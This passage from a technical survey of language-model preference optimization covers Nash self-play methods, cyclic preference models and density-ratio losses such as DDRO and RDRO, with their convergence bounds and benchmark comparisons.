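L_INPO(π) = E ( h_t(y_w, y_l) − η/2 )²

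When ηβ = 1, the terms in π_t disappear and this becomes the IPO loss on fresh samples. With a smaller ηβ, the loss also keeps the new policy close to the previous one. Each round consists of generating pairs, labeling them and minimizing this loss.

### Convergence of the last policy

For Nash-MD, Munos and colleagues prove that each update satisfies

KL( π* ‖ π_{t+1} ) ≤ (1 − ηβ) KL( π* ‖ π_t ) + 2η²

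where π* is now the Nash policy of the game with the KL penalty. The penalty shrinks the divergence by a factor of 1 − ηβ, while the 2η² term allows for outward drift like that of multiplicative weights. Reducing the step size over time makes the drift fade faster than the pull, and after T updates the divergence is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). This is last-iterate convergence, which means that a developer can use the final model and discard the others.

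The guarantee is weak for realistic amounts of training. With β = 0.1, the limit on the divergence is 800/(T + 1). In the three-response cycle with a uniform reference policy, the divergence starts at 0.08, and the limit doesn't fall below that until about 10,000 updates. INPO has a similar 1/T guarantee. With three rounds and the β used in its experiments, about 0.0017, the limit exceeds two million. INPO's proof also assumes a bound on how far the log-probabilities stray from the reference policy's. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) point out in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* that nobody has verified this assumption and that doing so isn't straightforward.

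Later algorithms improve on these rates or on their conditions. Some results concern the duality gap, which is the best opponent's win rate against a policy minus the policy's win rate against that opponent. In the cycle, a policy that always produces A loses to C 70% of the time, so its gap is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The Nash policy has a gap of zero.

Optimistic mirror descent updates the policy using a prediction of the opponent's next move. In its common form, it replaces the latest win rate in the update with twice the latest win rate minus the previous one, which extrapolates the recent change. If C has just become stronger because A is more common, the policy moves toward C sooner and circles less. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, prove that the duality gap shrinks as 1/T instead of 1/√T, where T is the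 number of rounds, so halving the guaranteed gap takes twice as many rounds instead of four times as many. According to Zhou and colleagues, the result applies to the average policy, not the last one.

EGPO makes a trial move before each real one:

log π_{t+1/2}(y) = (1 − ηβ) log π_t(y) + ηβ log π_ref(y) + η P(y ≻ π_t) + constant

log π_{t+1}(y) = (1 − ηβ) log π_t(y) + ηβ log π_ref(y) + η P(y ≻ π_{t+1/2}) + constant

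The first line is the INPO update. The second starts again from π_t but uses win rates against the trial policy. If the win rates are exact, the divergence from the regularized Nash policy shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηβ with every update, with no drift term. Noisy win rates add an error that depends on the noise level but don't slow convergence.

The proof requires a step size of at most 1/(β + 2n + 1), where n is the number of possible responses. With three responses and β = 0.1, the divergence halves about every 49 updates. If responses are ten tokens long, there are 10^47 possible responses, and halving the divergence would take more than 10^48 updates. The constant in the Nash-MD bound doesn't depend on the number of responses, so Nash-MD has the more useful guarantee for a language model, even though it is nominally slower.

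EGPO has a more practical advantage over SPPO and INPO, which define the next policy as the one that minimizes a loss. Developers take only a limited number of gradient steps toward that policy, and the errors can accumulate from round to round. Zhou and colleagues show that each half of the EGPO update equals a single gradient step on a version of the IPO loss. This version samples two responses uniformly from all possible responses and compares each with a third response from the opponent. Because most random text is meaningless, Zhou and colleagues approximate uniform sampling for language models by sampling from the current model at a high temperature.

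Nash Prox addresses the assumption that each response has its own adjustable probability. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) first studies ordinary self-play by policy gradient and shows that it is equivalent to IPO on fresh samples. When responses share parameters, the paper's convergence proof for self-play requires a sufficiently strong KL penalty. Nash Prox removes this condition by solving a sequence of easier games, each with an additional penalty α KL(π ‖ π_k) for moving away from the previous solution, π_k. If every game is solved exactly, the divergence from the regularized Nash policy shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + β/(2α) per game. With α = 10β, it halves in about 15 games.

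The method has the same overall rate as ordinary self-play with a strong penalty, but improves the conditions under which that rate holds. It needs on the order of 1/ε² comparisons to come within ε of the equilibrium for a single prompt, and 1/ε⁴ in the general case with many prompts, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the error therefore takes 4 or 16 times as many comparisons, respectively. The analysis covers some classes of policies with shared parameters, but its assumptions may not hold for a large neural network.

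In practice, Nash Prox doesn't solve the games one by one. It replaces π_k with a slowly moving average of the model's past parameters, π_avg, and minimizes

E ( h(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2(α + β)) )²

where h is the INPO expression with η = 1/(α + β) and π_avg in place of π_t. The two losses are otherwise identical, so the practical difference is that INPO keeps the model close to the last round's policy and Nash Prox keeps it close to a running average.

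| Method | Guarantee, apart from constants and logarithmic factors | Policy it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Duality gap of 1/√T | Average |
| Nash-MD | Divergence of 1/(β²T) | Last |
| INPO | Duality gap of 1/√T; divergence of 1/(β²T) | Average; last |
| Optimistic mirror descent | Duality gap of 1/T | Average |
| EGPO | Divergence of (1 − ηβ)^T, plus an error from noise | Last |
| Proximal method behind Nash Prox | Divergence of (1 + β/(2α))^(−k) after k games, plus an error from solving them inexactly | Last |

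### Preference models that can represent cycles

All these algorithms need a source of preferences, and an objective that allows for cyclic preferences is pointless if that source can only produce rankings. A preference model that processes two responses together can represent cycles, but its prediction may depend on their order, and it must process every pair separately. The General Preference Model (GPM), the vector model of Zhang and colleagues, processes each response only once.

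In two dimensions, the log-odds of preferring a response with vector (a, b) to one with vector (c, d) are

s = ad − bc

For the even cycle of three vectors 120 degrees apart, suppose that A has the vector (1, 0), B has (−0.5, 0.87) and C has (−0.5, −0.87). Then

- A against B: 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87
- B against C: (−0.5) × (−0.87) − 0.87 × (−0.5) = 0.87
- C against A: (−0.5) × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

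Log-odds of 0.87 correspond to a probability of 70%, so each response beats the next 70% of the time.

Vectors of different lengths can represent the uneven cycle of 90%, 60% and 70%, for example (1, 0) for A, (0, 2.20) for B and (−0.18, −0.85) for C. But Zhang and colleagues make every vector the same length to keep training stable, with a scale that depends only on the prompt. In two dimensions, equal-length vectors can form a three-way cycle only if the largest log-odds are smaller than the sum of the other two. Here the largest is 2.20 and the other two, 0.41 and 0.85, sum to 1.26, so equal-length vectors need more than two dimensions to represent this cycle.

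In May 2026, Huang and colleagues published a method that separates the transitive part of the preferences from the cyclic part. They start from a theorem that any antisymmetric score splits uniquely into a difference of rewards and a remainder that averages to zero for every response. For the uneven cycle, the reward of each response is its average log-odds against all three responses, where its log-odds against itself are zero.

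| Comparison | Log-odds | From the rewards | Cyclic remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2.20 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| B over C | 0.41 | −0.74 | 1.15 |
| C over A | 0.85 | −0.30 | 1.15 |

The rewards are 0.45 for A, −0.60 for B and 0.15 for C. Accounting for these rewards leaves a perfectly even cycle, which three equal-length vectors can represent in two dimensions. The rewards depend on the opponents used for the averages, so the division between rewards and cycle isn't a fixed property of people's preferences. The training loss doesn't force the vector part to average to zero, and the theory relies on the vectors being spread evenly in all directions.

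Huang and colleagues use this model in a version of SPPO called Dynamic Self-Play Preference Optimization (DSPPO). Training starts with the transitive part of the preferences and gradually adds the cyclic part, so that the policy learns general quality first.

### Results from 2023 to 2026

Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD on summaries of Reddit posts, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The best version won 59.8% of comparisons with a model trained by RLHF, while plain self-play won 48.9%. A policy trained only to beat the supervised starting model did so 94.3% of the time but won 14.8% against the RLHF model. Training against a weak fixed opponent can therefore produce a policy that does poorly against stronger ones. Munos and colleagues caution that RLHF used a reward model and Nash-MD used a separate preference model, whose quality also affects the results. They did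 not intend the experiment to show that either approach is better.

INPO's experiments in 2024 used a supervised model based on Llama-3-8B. Every method in the table trained for three rounds on new responses, labeled by either a Bradley-Terry reward model or a preference model that reads both responses. GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses to the benchmarks.

| Method | Source of labels | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
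|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 16.0% | 10.2% |
| Iterative DPO | Reward model | 28.3% | 24.2% |
| Iterative DPO | Preference model | 28.5% | 29.6% |
| SPPO | Preference model | 32.8% | 29.2% |
| INPO | Reward model | 37.6% | 34.7% |
| INPO | Preference model | 42.6% | 37.8% |

With the preference model, INPO beat iterative DPO by 14.1 points on AlpacaEval and 8.2 on Arena-Hard. The margins fell to 6.4 and 5.4 points when training started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already gone through preference training. With either starting model, INPO averaged about one point higher than iterative DPO on six tests of knowledge and reasoning.

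Zhou and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. EGPO's best checkpoint beat the reference policy 77.4% of the time, compared with 72.9% for Nash-MD and 72.8% for a version of online IPO. It beat Nash-MD's two best checkpoints 53–54% of the time. The researchers computed these win rates with the same preference model they used for training, so the results measure how well each algorithm optimized that model. The comparison did not include DPO.

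Tiapkin and colleagues started from Gemma-3-4B and used a 2-billion-parameter model to label new pairs of responses during training. A separate 27-billion-parameter model judged the results. Nash Prox beat online DPO 53.4% of the time and online IPO 56.3% of the time. Tiapkin and colleagues left out Nash-MD and EGPO because the available implementations would have needed about 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration.

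Huang and colleagues report the most recent figures. With a preference model based on Gemma-2B-it, their method reached 44.75% on length-controlled AlpacaEval and 46.8% on Arena-Hard, ahead of SPPO with either a Bradley-Terry model or GPM. These results reflect both a new preference model and a new training schedule.

### What the margins can show

When a Nash method is compared with offline DPO, part of its gain can come from training on fresh responses rather than from the Nash objective. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* cites a 2024 study by Tang and colleagues for the finding that online methods usually do better than offline ones. The practical version of Direct Nash Optimization, another 2024 method, replaces the Nash objective with the DPO loss on fresh data, so it amounts to online DPO with a different derivation.

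The INPO and Nash Prox experiments avoid this problem because their DPO baselines also sample fresh responses. INPO still leads iterative DPO by 9.3 points on AlpacaEval when both learn from the Bradley-Terry reward model. Labels from that model contain no cycles, so better handling of cyclic preferences cannot explain this lead.

The training data could hardly have contained preference cycles. Zhang and colleagues generated eight responses to each prompt, kept only the best and the worst, and used new prompts in each round, so each prompt had only one comparison, which can't form a cycle. Choosing the best and worst responses also departs from the theory, which requires two independent samples from the current policy.

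INPO's gain may instead come from the form of its loss, which aims for a finite margin and keeps each new policy close to the last one. The penalty for moving away from the reference policy added only 1.0 to 2.2 points on AlpacaEval. Tuning may also have helped, since Zhang and colleagues tried five step sizes for INPO but used the published implementation of iterative DPO.

If handling preference cycles were important, INPO should benefit more than iterative DPO from a preference model that can represent them. On AlpacaEval, replacing the reward model with the preference model raised INPO's score by 5.0 points and iterative DPO's by 0.2. But on Arena-Hard, iterative DPO gained 5.4 points and INPO gained 3.1. The preference model is also more accurate than the reward model on standard tests, which could help either method even if the preferences contain no cycles.

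The GPM experiments come closer to isolating the effect of the preference model. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SPPO and their own variant, General Preference Optimization (GPO), which uses log-odds instead of win rates. They ran each algorithm with Bradley-Terry and GPM preference models of two sizes. The table gives AlpacaEval results after three rounds, judged by GPT-4 Turbo, with the Bradley-Terry figure first in each cell.

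| Algorithm and size of preference model | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, 2B | 42.1% → 45.6% | 40.0% → 36.1% | 2,136 → 2,498 |
| GPO, 2B | 44.2% → 48.3% | 42.2% → 37.7% | 2,151 → 2,582 |
| SPPO, 8B | 40.9% → 41.6% | 42.6% → 39.5% | 1,948 → 2,385 |
| GPO, 8B | 38.6% → 41.5% | 40.4% → 39.0% | 1,969 → 3,249 |

GPM had a higher raw win rate but a lower length-controlled win rate in all four comparisons. Its answers were 17% to 65% longer. The judge's preference for long answers could explain the gains in raw win rate, which Zhang and colleagues emphasize. The length correction doesn't adjust for other aspects of style, so even a length-controlled gain might not reflect better content.

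GPM also scored higher than a Bradley-Terry model on RewardBench, a test of reward models. The average score rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with Gemma-2B-it and from 90.6% to 91.9% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. RewardBench tests whether a model picks the better of two responses and doesn't test for cycles among three, so these gains aren't evidence of cycles either. The vectors may simply make the smaller model easier to train or give it more capacity.

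Online DPO also did better than the theory might suggest in the Nash Prox experiment, beating online IPO 52.8% of the time even though online DPO assumes Bradley-Terry and online IPO optimizes a general-preference objective. Both methods used the same starting model and preference model. The only difference Tiapkin and colleagues emphasize between online IPO and Nash Prox is the penalty toward the running average, which again suggests that the gain comes from stable optimization.

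Zhou and colleagues claim that their results show non-transitive preferences. Magnetic preference optimization (MPO), another self-play method, beat Nash-MD in direct comparisons but had a lower win rate against the reference policy. For one pair of checkpoints, MPO beat Nash-MD 50.8% of the time, Nash-MD beat the reference 72.9% of the time and MPO beat the reference 70.2% of the time. MPO beats both of the others, so these preferences do not form a cycle. They violate only strong stochastic transitivity, by 2.7 percentage points, and averaging over many prompts can produce such a violation even if the preferences for each prompt follow a Bradley-Terry model.

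Nash methods have a clearer advantage when researchers build cycles into the preferences. Tiapkin and colleagues constructed a game in which no Bradley-Terry model fits the preference probabilities. Nash Prox came closest to the equilibrium, while online DPO diverged. Huang and colleagues' model offers a way to study whether ordinary prompts resemble this game. A developer could train one policy with the full preference score and another with the cyclic term set to zero, keep the prompts, sampling and loss the same, and ask people to compare the two policies' answers.

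## Learning the distribution of preferred responses

The methods described so far learn from comparisons between two responses. Higuchi and Suzuki's direct density ratio optimization (DDRO) learns from labels on single responses and trains the policy to reproduce the distribution of preferred responses.

### Preferred and non-preferred responses

Suppose the reference policy answers a prompt many times and annotators mark each answer as preferred or not preferred. Write a(y) for the probability that an annotator approves of response y, and t for the overall share of approved answers. The preferred distribution p₊ describes the approved answers, and the non-preferred distribution p₋ describes the rest:

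p₊(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) a(y) / t

p₋(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) (1 − a(y)) / (1 − t)

Together they make up everything the reference policy wrote:

π_ref(y|x) = t p₊(y|x) + (1 − t) p₋(y|x)

If the reference policy generated all the labeled responses, this equation holds with a separate t for each prompt. Higuchi and Suzuki assume it holds with the same t for every prompt.

For example, suppose the reference policy produces A, B and C equally often, and annotators approve of them 80%, 60% and 10% of the time. Then t is 50%, and p₊, the policy that DDRO is designed to learn, gives the three responses probabilities of 53%, 40% and 7%.

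### Matching a density ratio

A density ratio compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same response. DDRO uses g* = p₋/p₊, which is 0.25 for A, 0.67 for B and 9 for C. Dividing the mixture equation by p₊ gives

g*(y|x) = ( π_ref(y|x)/p₊(y|x) − t ) / (1 − t)

Putting the trainable policy π in place of p₊ gives a model of this ratio:

g_π(y|x) = ( π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x) − t ) / (1 − t)

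The two ratios are equal exactly when π = p₊. To bring them together, DDRO minimizes a Bregman divergence, which is the gap between a strictly convex function f and its tangent line:

f(g*) − f(g_π) − f′(g_π)(g* − g_π)

The gap is never negative and is zero only when g_π = g*. Nobody knows g*, but the training loss doesn't require it. The first term doesn't depend on the policy. In the last term, averaging g* f′(g_π) over preferred responses is the same as averaging f′(g_π) over non-preferred ones, because p₊ g* = p₋. Apart from a constant, the loss is therefore

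L = E₊[ f′(g_π) g_π − f(g_π) ] − E₋[ f′(g_π) ]

where E₊ and E₋ are averages over the preferred and non-preferred data. Higuchi and Suzuki use f(u) = u log u − (1 + u) log(1 + u), which gives

L_DDRO = E₊ log(1 + g_π) + E₋ log(1 + 1/g_π)

This is the loss of a logistic classifier that estimates the probability that a response came from the preferred data as 1/(1 + g_π). In the example, the best estimates are 80%, 60% and 10%, which are the approval rates.

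When t = 1/2, the loss has a simpler form. With ρ = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), it equals

−E₊ log ρ − E₋ log(2 − ρ) + constant

The first term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, and the second makes non-preferred responses less likely.

### The consistency theorem

Higuchi and Suzuki prove that the average squared difference between the trained policy's probabilities and those of p₊ is at most

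( 2(1 − t)² / (t² m² μ) ) · ( estimation error + lowest achievable loss )

Here m is the smallest probability that p₊ gives to any response it can produce, and μ measures the curvature of f. The estimation error usually shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the size of the smaller dataset. If the network can express p₊, the lowest achievable loss is zero, and the policy converges to p₊ as n grows, no matter how people compare responses. This is why Higuchi and Suzuki call the method statistically consistent.

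The theorem guarantees little for a finite dataset. There are about 10^47 possible ten-token responses. If p₊ can produce all of them, m is at most 10^−47, so the factor 1/m² is at least 10^94. The proof also requires g_π to stay within a bounded interval for every policy in the class.

Like DDRO, supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone converges to p₊ if the network can express it, because maximum likelihood recovers the distribution that generated the data. DDRO might need fewer examples, since it also uses the non-preferred responses and the reference policy's probabilities. The DDRO experiments don't test this, because they don't include supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses as a baseline.

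### The different targets of KTO and BCO

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), the method of Ethayarajh and colleagues, learns from the same kind of labels but assumes a model of how people value responses. In prospect theory, gains and losses are relative to a reference point, and each additional one matters less. KTO applies this idea to the log-ratio r = log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Its loss is

λ₊ ( 1 − σ(β(r − z₀)) ) for a preferred response

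λ₋ ( 1 − σ(β(z₀ − r)) ) for a non-preferred response

The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference policy. Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it with little compute by matching each prompt in a batch with a response to another prompt.

The curve and the reference point are assumptions about people, as is the logistic link in the Bradley-Terry model. Ethayarajh and colleagues chose the logistic curve partly because the original formula from prospect theory was numerically unstable. Their recommended weights also differ from what psychologists measured. In experiments with money, the median person weighed losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, but KTO usually worked best when preferred examples had 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of non-preferred ones.

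KTO can work well even if the psychological theory behind it is wrong. In Ethayarajh and colleagues' experiments, it matched or outperformed DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. One model trained on UltraFeedback correctly answered 53.5% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K with KTO and 40.0% with DPO. Replacing KTO's value curve with log σ, the curve in the DPO loss, lowered KTO's score by 11 points. KTO's logistic value curve flattens at both ends, so examples whose log-ratios are far from the reference point have little effect on training. This limits the damage from mistaken labels, but the model can also learn too little from difficult examples with correct labels.

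Jung and colleagues introduced binary classifier optimization (BCO) in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024). Like DDRO, BCO trains a classifier to separate preferred from non-preferred responses, but the log-odds of BCO's classifier are the DPO implicit reward minus a shift δ. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes δ as the average implicit reward of the positive and negative samples.

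Without the shift, the BCO loss for a chosen and a rejected response is always higher than the DPO loss for the same pair, so lowering it lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss. For example, if the implicit rewards are 2 for the chosen response and 1 for the rejected one, the DPO loss is 0.31 and the unshifted BCO loss is 1.44. A shift of δ = 1.5 reduces the BCO loss to 0.95, which is a tighter bound.

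Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, derive the policies that these losses favor with unlimited data. BCO leads to

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) ( p₊(y|x)/p₋(y|x) )^(1/β)

This is also DPO's target when the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from p₊ and p₋, because log(p₊/p₋) is then a Bradley-Terry reward, as Pukdee and colleagues showed. The derivation for KTO depends only on whether p₊/p₋ is above or below 1, but it assumes that each response's log-ratio can vary freely. Because a policy's probabilities must sum to 1, KTO's target also depends on the difference between p₊ and p₋. The table shows the targets for the three responses, with equal weights for KTO.

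| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 80% | 60% | 10% |
| Reference policy | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| DDRO | 53% | 40% | 7% |
| KTO, β = 0.1 | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| BCO, β = 0.1 | 99.99% | 0.01% | 0% |

A developer who wants the response with the highest approval rate would choose BCO here. DDRO is the only one of the three that converges to p₊, which is an advantage only if the developer wants that policy.

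### DDRO against KTO, BCO and DPO

Higuchi and Suzuki trained three Pythia models and LLaMA 7B on two versions of UltraFeedback. UF-G contains single responses labeled for helpfulness. UF-B pairs the highest-scoring response to each prompt with a randomly chosen other response. They split these pairs into single labeled responses for DDRO and kept them together for DPO. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates, with Llama3-70B-Instruct as the judge.

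| Model | KTO, UF-G | BCO, UF-G | DDRO, UF-G | DPO, UF-B | DDRO, UF-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 73.6% | 42.8% | 58.4% | 57.9% | 66.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 72.1% | 49.3% | 57.4% | 58.9% | 67.0% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 73.4% | 64.7% | 59.9% | 58.0% | 64.1% |
| LLaMA 7B | 66.4% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 55.6% | 59.7% |

KTO led DDRO on UF-G by about 14 to 15 points for every model, though Higuchi and Suzuki describe the lead as slight. DDRO beat BCO for three of the four models. On UF-B, DDRO beat DPO by 4 to 8 points, even though splitting the pairs discards information.

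The methods differ less clearly on four other benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, DDRO did better than KTO and BCO for every model, but it led BCO by at most 2.1 points. The Pythia models scored about 25% on MMLU, which is what guessing among its four answer choices would give, and about 3% or less on GSM8K, so small differences between the methods on these two tests mean little.

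### Why DDRO is unstable

Training on the original DDRO loss produced sudden spikes in the gradient. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, trace these spikes to the ratio p₋/p₊. The ratio becomes very large when annotators very rarely approve of a response, because p₊ is then close to zero, and it is infinite when they never approve of it.

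The loss at t = 1/2 shows how a spike can arise during training. On a non-preferred response, the loss is −log(2 − ρ), and its gradient is ρ/(2 − ρ) times the gradient of the response's log-probability. This factor is 1 at the start, when ρ = 1, but rises to 19 at ρ = 1.9 and 199 at ρ = 1.99, so a few non-preferred responses can dominate the gradient for a whole batch. Above ρ = 2, the loss is undefined. A 100-token response reaches ρ = 2 if each token becomes just 0.7% more likely, so an update that makes the model's general style more fluent could be enough.

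Higuchi and Suzuki apply S(u) = log σ(u) to the loss on each response to prevent the spikes. Takahashi and colleagues point out that this changes the objective, so the consistency guarantee no longer applies to the version that developers train.

The change can be large. At t = 1/2, the modified loss equals

−E₊ log(2 + ρ) − E₋ log(4 − ρ) + constant

Suppose every response has an approval rate a(y) between 1/3 and 2/3. The original loss is lowest at ρ = 2a(y), which is p₊, but the modified loss is lowest at ρ = 6a(y) − 2. The modified loss therefore moves each probability three times as far from its value under the reference policy as it should. For example, a response with 60% approval becomes 1.6 times as likely instead of 1.2 times, and a response with 40% approval falls to 0.4 times its original probability instead of 0.8 times.

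This fits Takahashi and colleagues' observation that DDRO changed the log-probabilities of both kinds of responses by large amounts during training. Higuchi and Suzuki's full objective includes a KL penalty, but they left it out of the gradient to keep training stable, so it cannot limit how far the policy moves.

### RDRO and a ratio with an upper limit

Relative density ratio optimization (RDRO), the alternative of Takahashi and colleagues, keeps p₊ as the target but estimates a different ratio. They write α for the share of preferred responses, t above, and define

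r*(y|x) = p₊(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) = p₊(y|x) / ( α p₊(y|x) + (1 − α) p₋(y|x) )

The denominator is at least α p₊, so r* can't exceed 1/α. The model of this ratio is r_π = π/π_ref, which equals r* when π = p₊. The same logistic Bregman divergence as before, now averaged over the reference policy's responses, gives

L_RDRO = E_ref log(1 + r_π) + E₊ log(1 + 1/r_π)

The mixture assumption then replaces the average over the reference policy with α E₊ + (1 − α) E₋. With T = log r_π and φ(T) = log(1 + e^T), the loss becomes

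L_RDRO = E₊[ (1 + α) φ(T) − T ] + E₋[ (1 − α) φ(T) ]

The gradient of this loss is an average of ∇log π(y|x), with each response weighted by

(1 + α) σ(T) − 1 if it is preferred

(1 − α) σ(T) if it is not preferred

Training moves against the gradient, so a negative weight makes a response more likely and a positive weight makes it less likely. The table compares the weights at α = t = 0.5 with those of the original DDRO loss.

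| Policy's probability relative to the reference | RDRO, preferred | RDRO, non-preferred | DDRO, preferred | DDRO, non-preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 times | −0.50 | 0.17 | −1 | 0.33 |
| Equal | −0.25 | 0.25 | −1 | 1 |
| 1.9 times | −0.02 | 0.33 | −1 | 19 |
| 2 times | 0 | 0.33 | −1 | Infinite |
| 4 times | 0.20 | 0.40 | −1 | Undefined |

At the start of training, RDRO pushes the probability of preferred responses up and that of non-preferred responses down, with equal weights of 0.25. A preferred response's weight reaches zero when the response is twice as likely as under the reference policy, and beyond that point RDRO pushes its probability back down. The weights stay between −1 and 1, so a single response can't dominate a batch through its weight, although ∇log π can still be large.

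Takahashi and colleagues prove consistency for the loss they actually train. Their bound has the same 1/√n rate as DDRO's but lacks the factor 1/m². It is still hard to interpret for a language model because the error it limits is a squared difference between response probabilities, and long responses have tiny probabilities under any policy. If neither the policy nor p₊ gives any response a probability above 10^−10, the error is at most 10^−20 before training begins. The bound also requires a minimum curvature for f. With the logistic choice of f, this requires an upper limit on π/π_ref for every policy in the class, not just for p₊.

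### Experiments with RDRO

Takahashi and colleagues trained instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models on two datasets. UF-G has 6,088 preferred and 9,644 non-preferred responses. MIX-14K has 6,750 of each, which they got by splitting the pairs in another dataset. For DPO and SimPO, they used the original pairs. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, averaged over three runs.

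| Method and data | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO, UF-G | 5.2% | 7.9% | 9.9% | 9.3% |
| DDRO, UF-G | 5.4% | 7.9% | 12.1% | 15.7% |
| RDRO, UF-G | 5.6% | 8.9% | 12.6% | 17.3% |
| KTO, MIX-14K | 5.3% | 8.2% | 12.8% | 13.9% |
| DDRO, MIX-14K | 5.2% | 8.5% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| RDRO, MIX-14K | 5.3% | 8.8% | 12.7% | 17.1% |
| DPO, original pairs | 7.1% | 12.4% | 10.1% | 16.0% |
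| SimPO, original pairs | 6.6% | 12.6% | 9.8% | 15.9% |

On UF-G, RDRO scored highest for every model, and its lead over both KTO and DDRO was statistically significant for the two Llama models. On MIX-14K, RDRO and DDRO scored about the same. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that MIX-14K is easier to learn from because it has one preferred and one non-preferred response to every prompt, while UF-G has only one response per prompt.

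RDRO beat DPO by 2.7 and 1.1 points on the Llama models, but DPO beat RDRO by 1.8 points on the smaller Qwen model and 3.6 on the larger one. Knowing which response won each comparison can therefore help more than having a consistent estimate of p₊.

The comparison with KTO may be unfair. Takahashi and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for every method. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend starting KTO at 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times higher, and with that setting they reported 18.9% for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B after training on UltraFeedback. That is higher than every Llama 8B result here, though the training data differed.

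RDRO also did well on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. After training on UF-G, Llama 8B scored 70.1% with RDRO, 61.5% with DDRO and 19.0% with KTO. After training on MIX-14K, the scores were 69.4%, 69.9% and 66.8%, so KTO's low score reflects a failure on UF-G rather than a general weakness in reasoning.

### What it means to converge to p₊

DDRO and RDRO are both designed to recover p₊, but the value of recovering it depends on where the labeled responses come from. Suppose a developer draws two responses independently from the reference policy, asks an annotator to pick one, and labels the winner preferred and the loser non-preferred. Let w(y) be the win rate of response y against the reference policy, counting a comparison with itself as half a win.

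The probability that the first response is y and wins is π_ref(y) w(y). The probability that the second response is y and wins is the same. Every comparison has exactly one winner, so

p₊(y) = 2 π_ref(y) w(y)

By the same reasoning, p₋(y) = 2 π_ref(y) (1 − w(y)). The average of the two is π_ref(y), so the mixture assumption holds exactly, with t = 1/2 for every prompt.

In the earlier three-response cycle with a uniform reference policy, the win rates are 0.57 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.53 for C. The target p₊ therefore gives them probabilities of about 0.38, 0.27 and 0.36, close to the even split before training. B remains fairly common although 90% of annotators prefer A to it. This target is almost identical to IPO's at β = 0.5, a much stronger penalty than the β = 0.1 in the earlier examples. DDRO's stabilized loss would instead lead to probabilities of 0.47, 0.13 and 0.40.

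Because w(y) can't exceed 1, no response can more than double in probability. If the reference policy generates an answer 1% of the time and everyone prefers it to every other answer, p₊ generates it about 2% of the time. The probability of a poor response can change by a larger factor, since it falls almost to zero if the response always loses.

Another way to produce p₊ is to sample two answers from the reference policy and let a random annotator choose between them. Even if all annotators agree on a single ranking, the chosen answer beats a third answer from the reference policy only when the best of the three is among the first two, which happens two thirds of the time. A perfectly trained policy, which matches p₊, can therefore win at most about 67% of comparisons with the reference policy. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most log 2 − 1/2, or about 0.19.

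p₊ also does not always reproduce the split among annotators. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and 73% of annotators prefer the better one, p₊ gives the better response a probability of 73% only if every comparison includes both responses. With independent draws, half the pairs contain the same response twice, and the probability is 61.5%. A developer could raise it further by repeating the process with fresh responses from each new policy. In this example, it would reach 93% after five rounds. If preferences are cyclic, repeating the process can move the policy around the cycle, as in self-play.

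Cyclic preferences are also Higuchi and Suzuki's reason for avoiding the Bradley-Terry model. Their example is an even three-way cycle. With a uniform reference policy, each response has a win rate of one half, so p₊ equals the reference policy. DPO also stays at the reference policy when the data contain each pair equally often. In this case, a method that is consistent without a preference model leads to the same policy as DPO, whose preference model is wrong here.

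Thumbs-up labels can move p₊ further from the reference policy than comparisons can. With these labels, p₊ is the distribution of answers that the developer would get by sampling from the reference policy until an annotator approves of one. If annotators approve of only 10% of answers, a response that they always approve of is ten times as likely under p₊ as under the reference policy.

If the labeled responses come from other models, p₊ is not a reweighting of the reference policy. UltraFeedback's preferred responses, for example, may be much better than anything the trained model would usually write. Converging to p₊ then means imitating the models that wrote the preferred responses. The mixture assumption generally fails too, since the preferred and non-preferred responses together don't match what the reference policy produces. The published results are therefore evidence of how DDRO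 and RDRO perform as training losses when the conditions of their theorems don't hold.

### When approval rates differ between prompts

The assumption of a constant t is doubtful even when the reference policy writes every response, because models answer some prompts well and others badly. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard, and the reference policy gives each prompt one of two answers with equal probability. Annotators label each answer separately and approve 50% overall, so a developer sets t and α to 0.5.

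| | Easy prompt | Hard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the better and worse answers | 95% and 65% | 35% and 5% |
| True share of preferred answers | 80% | 20% |
| Probability of the better answer under p₊ | 59% | 88% |
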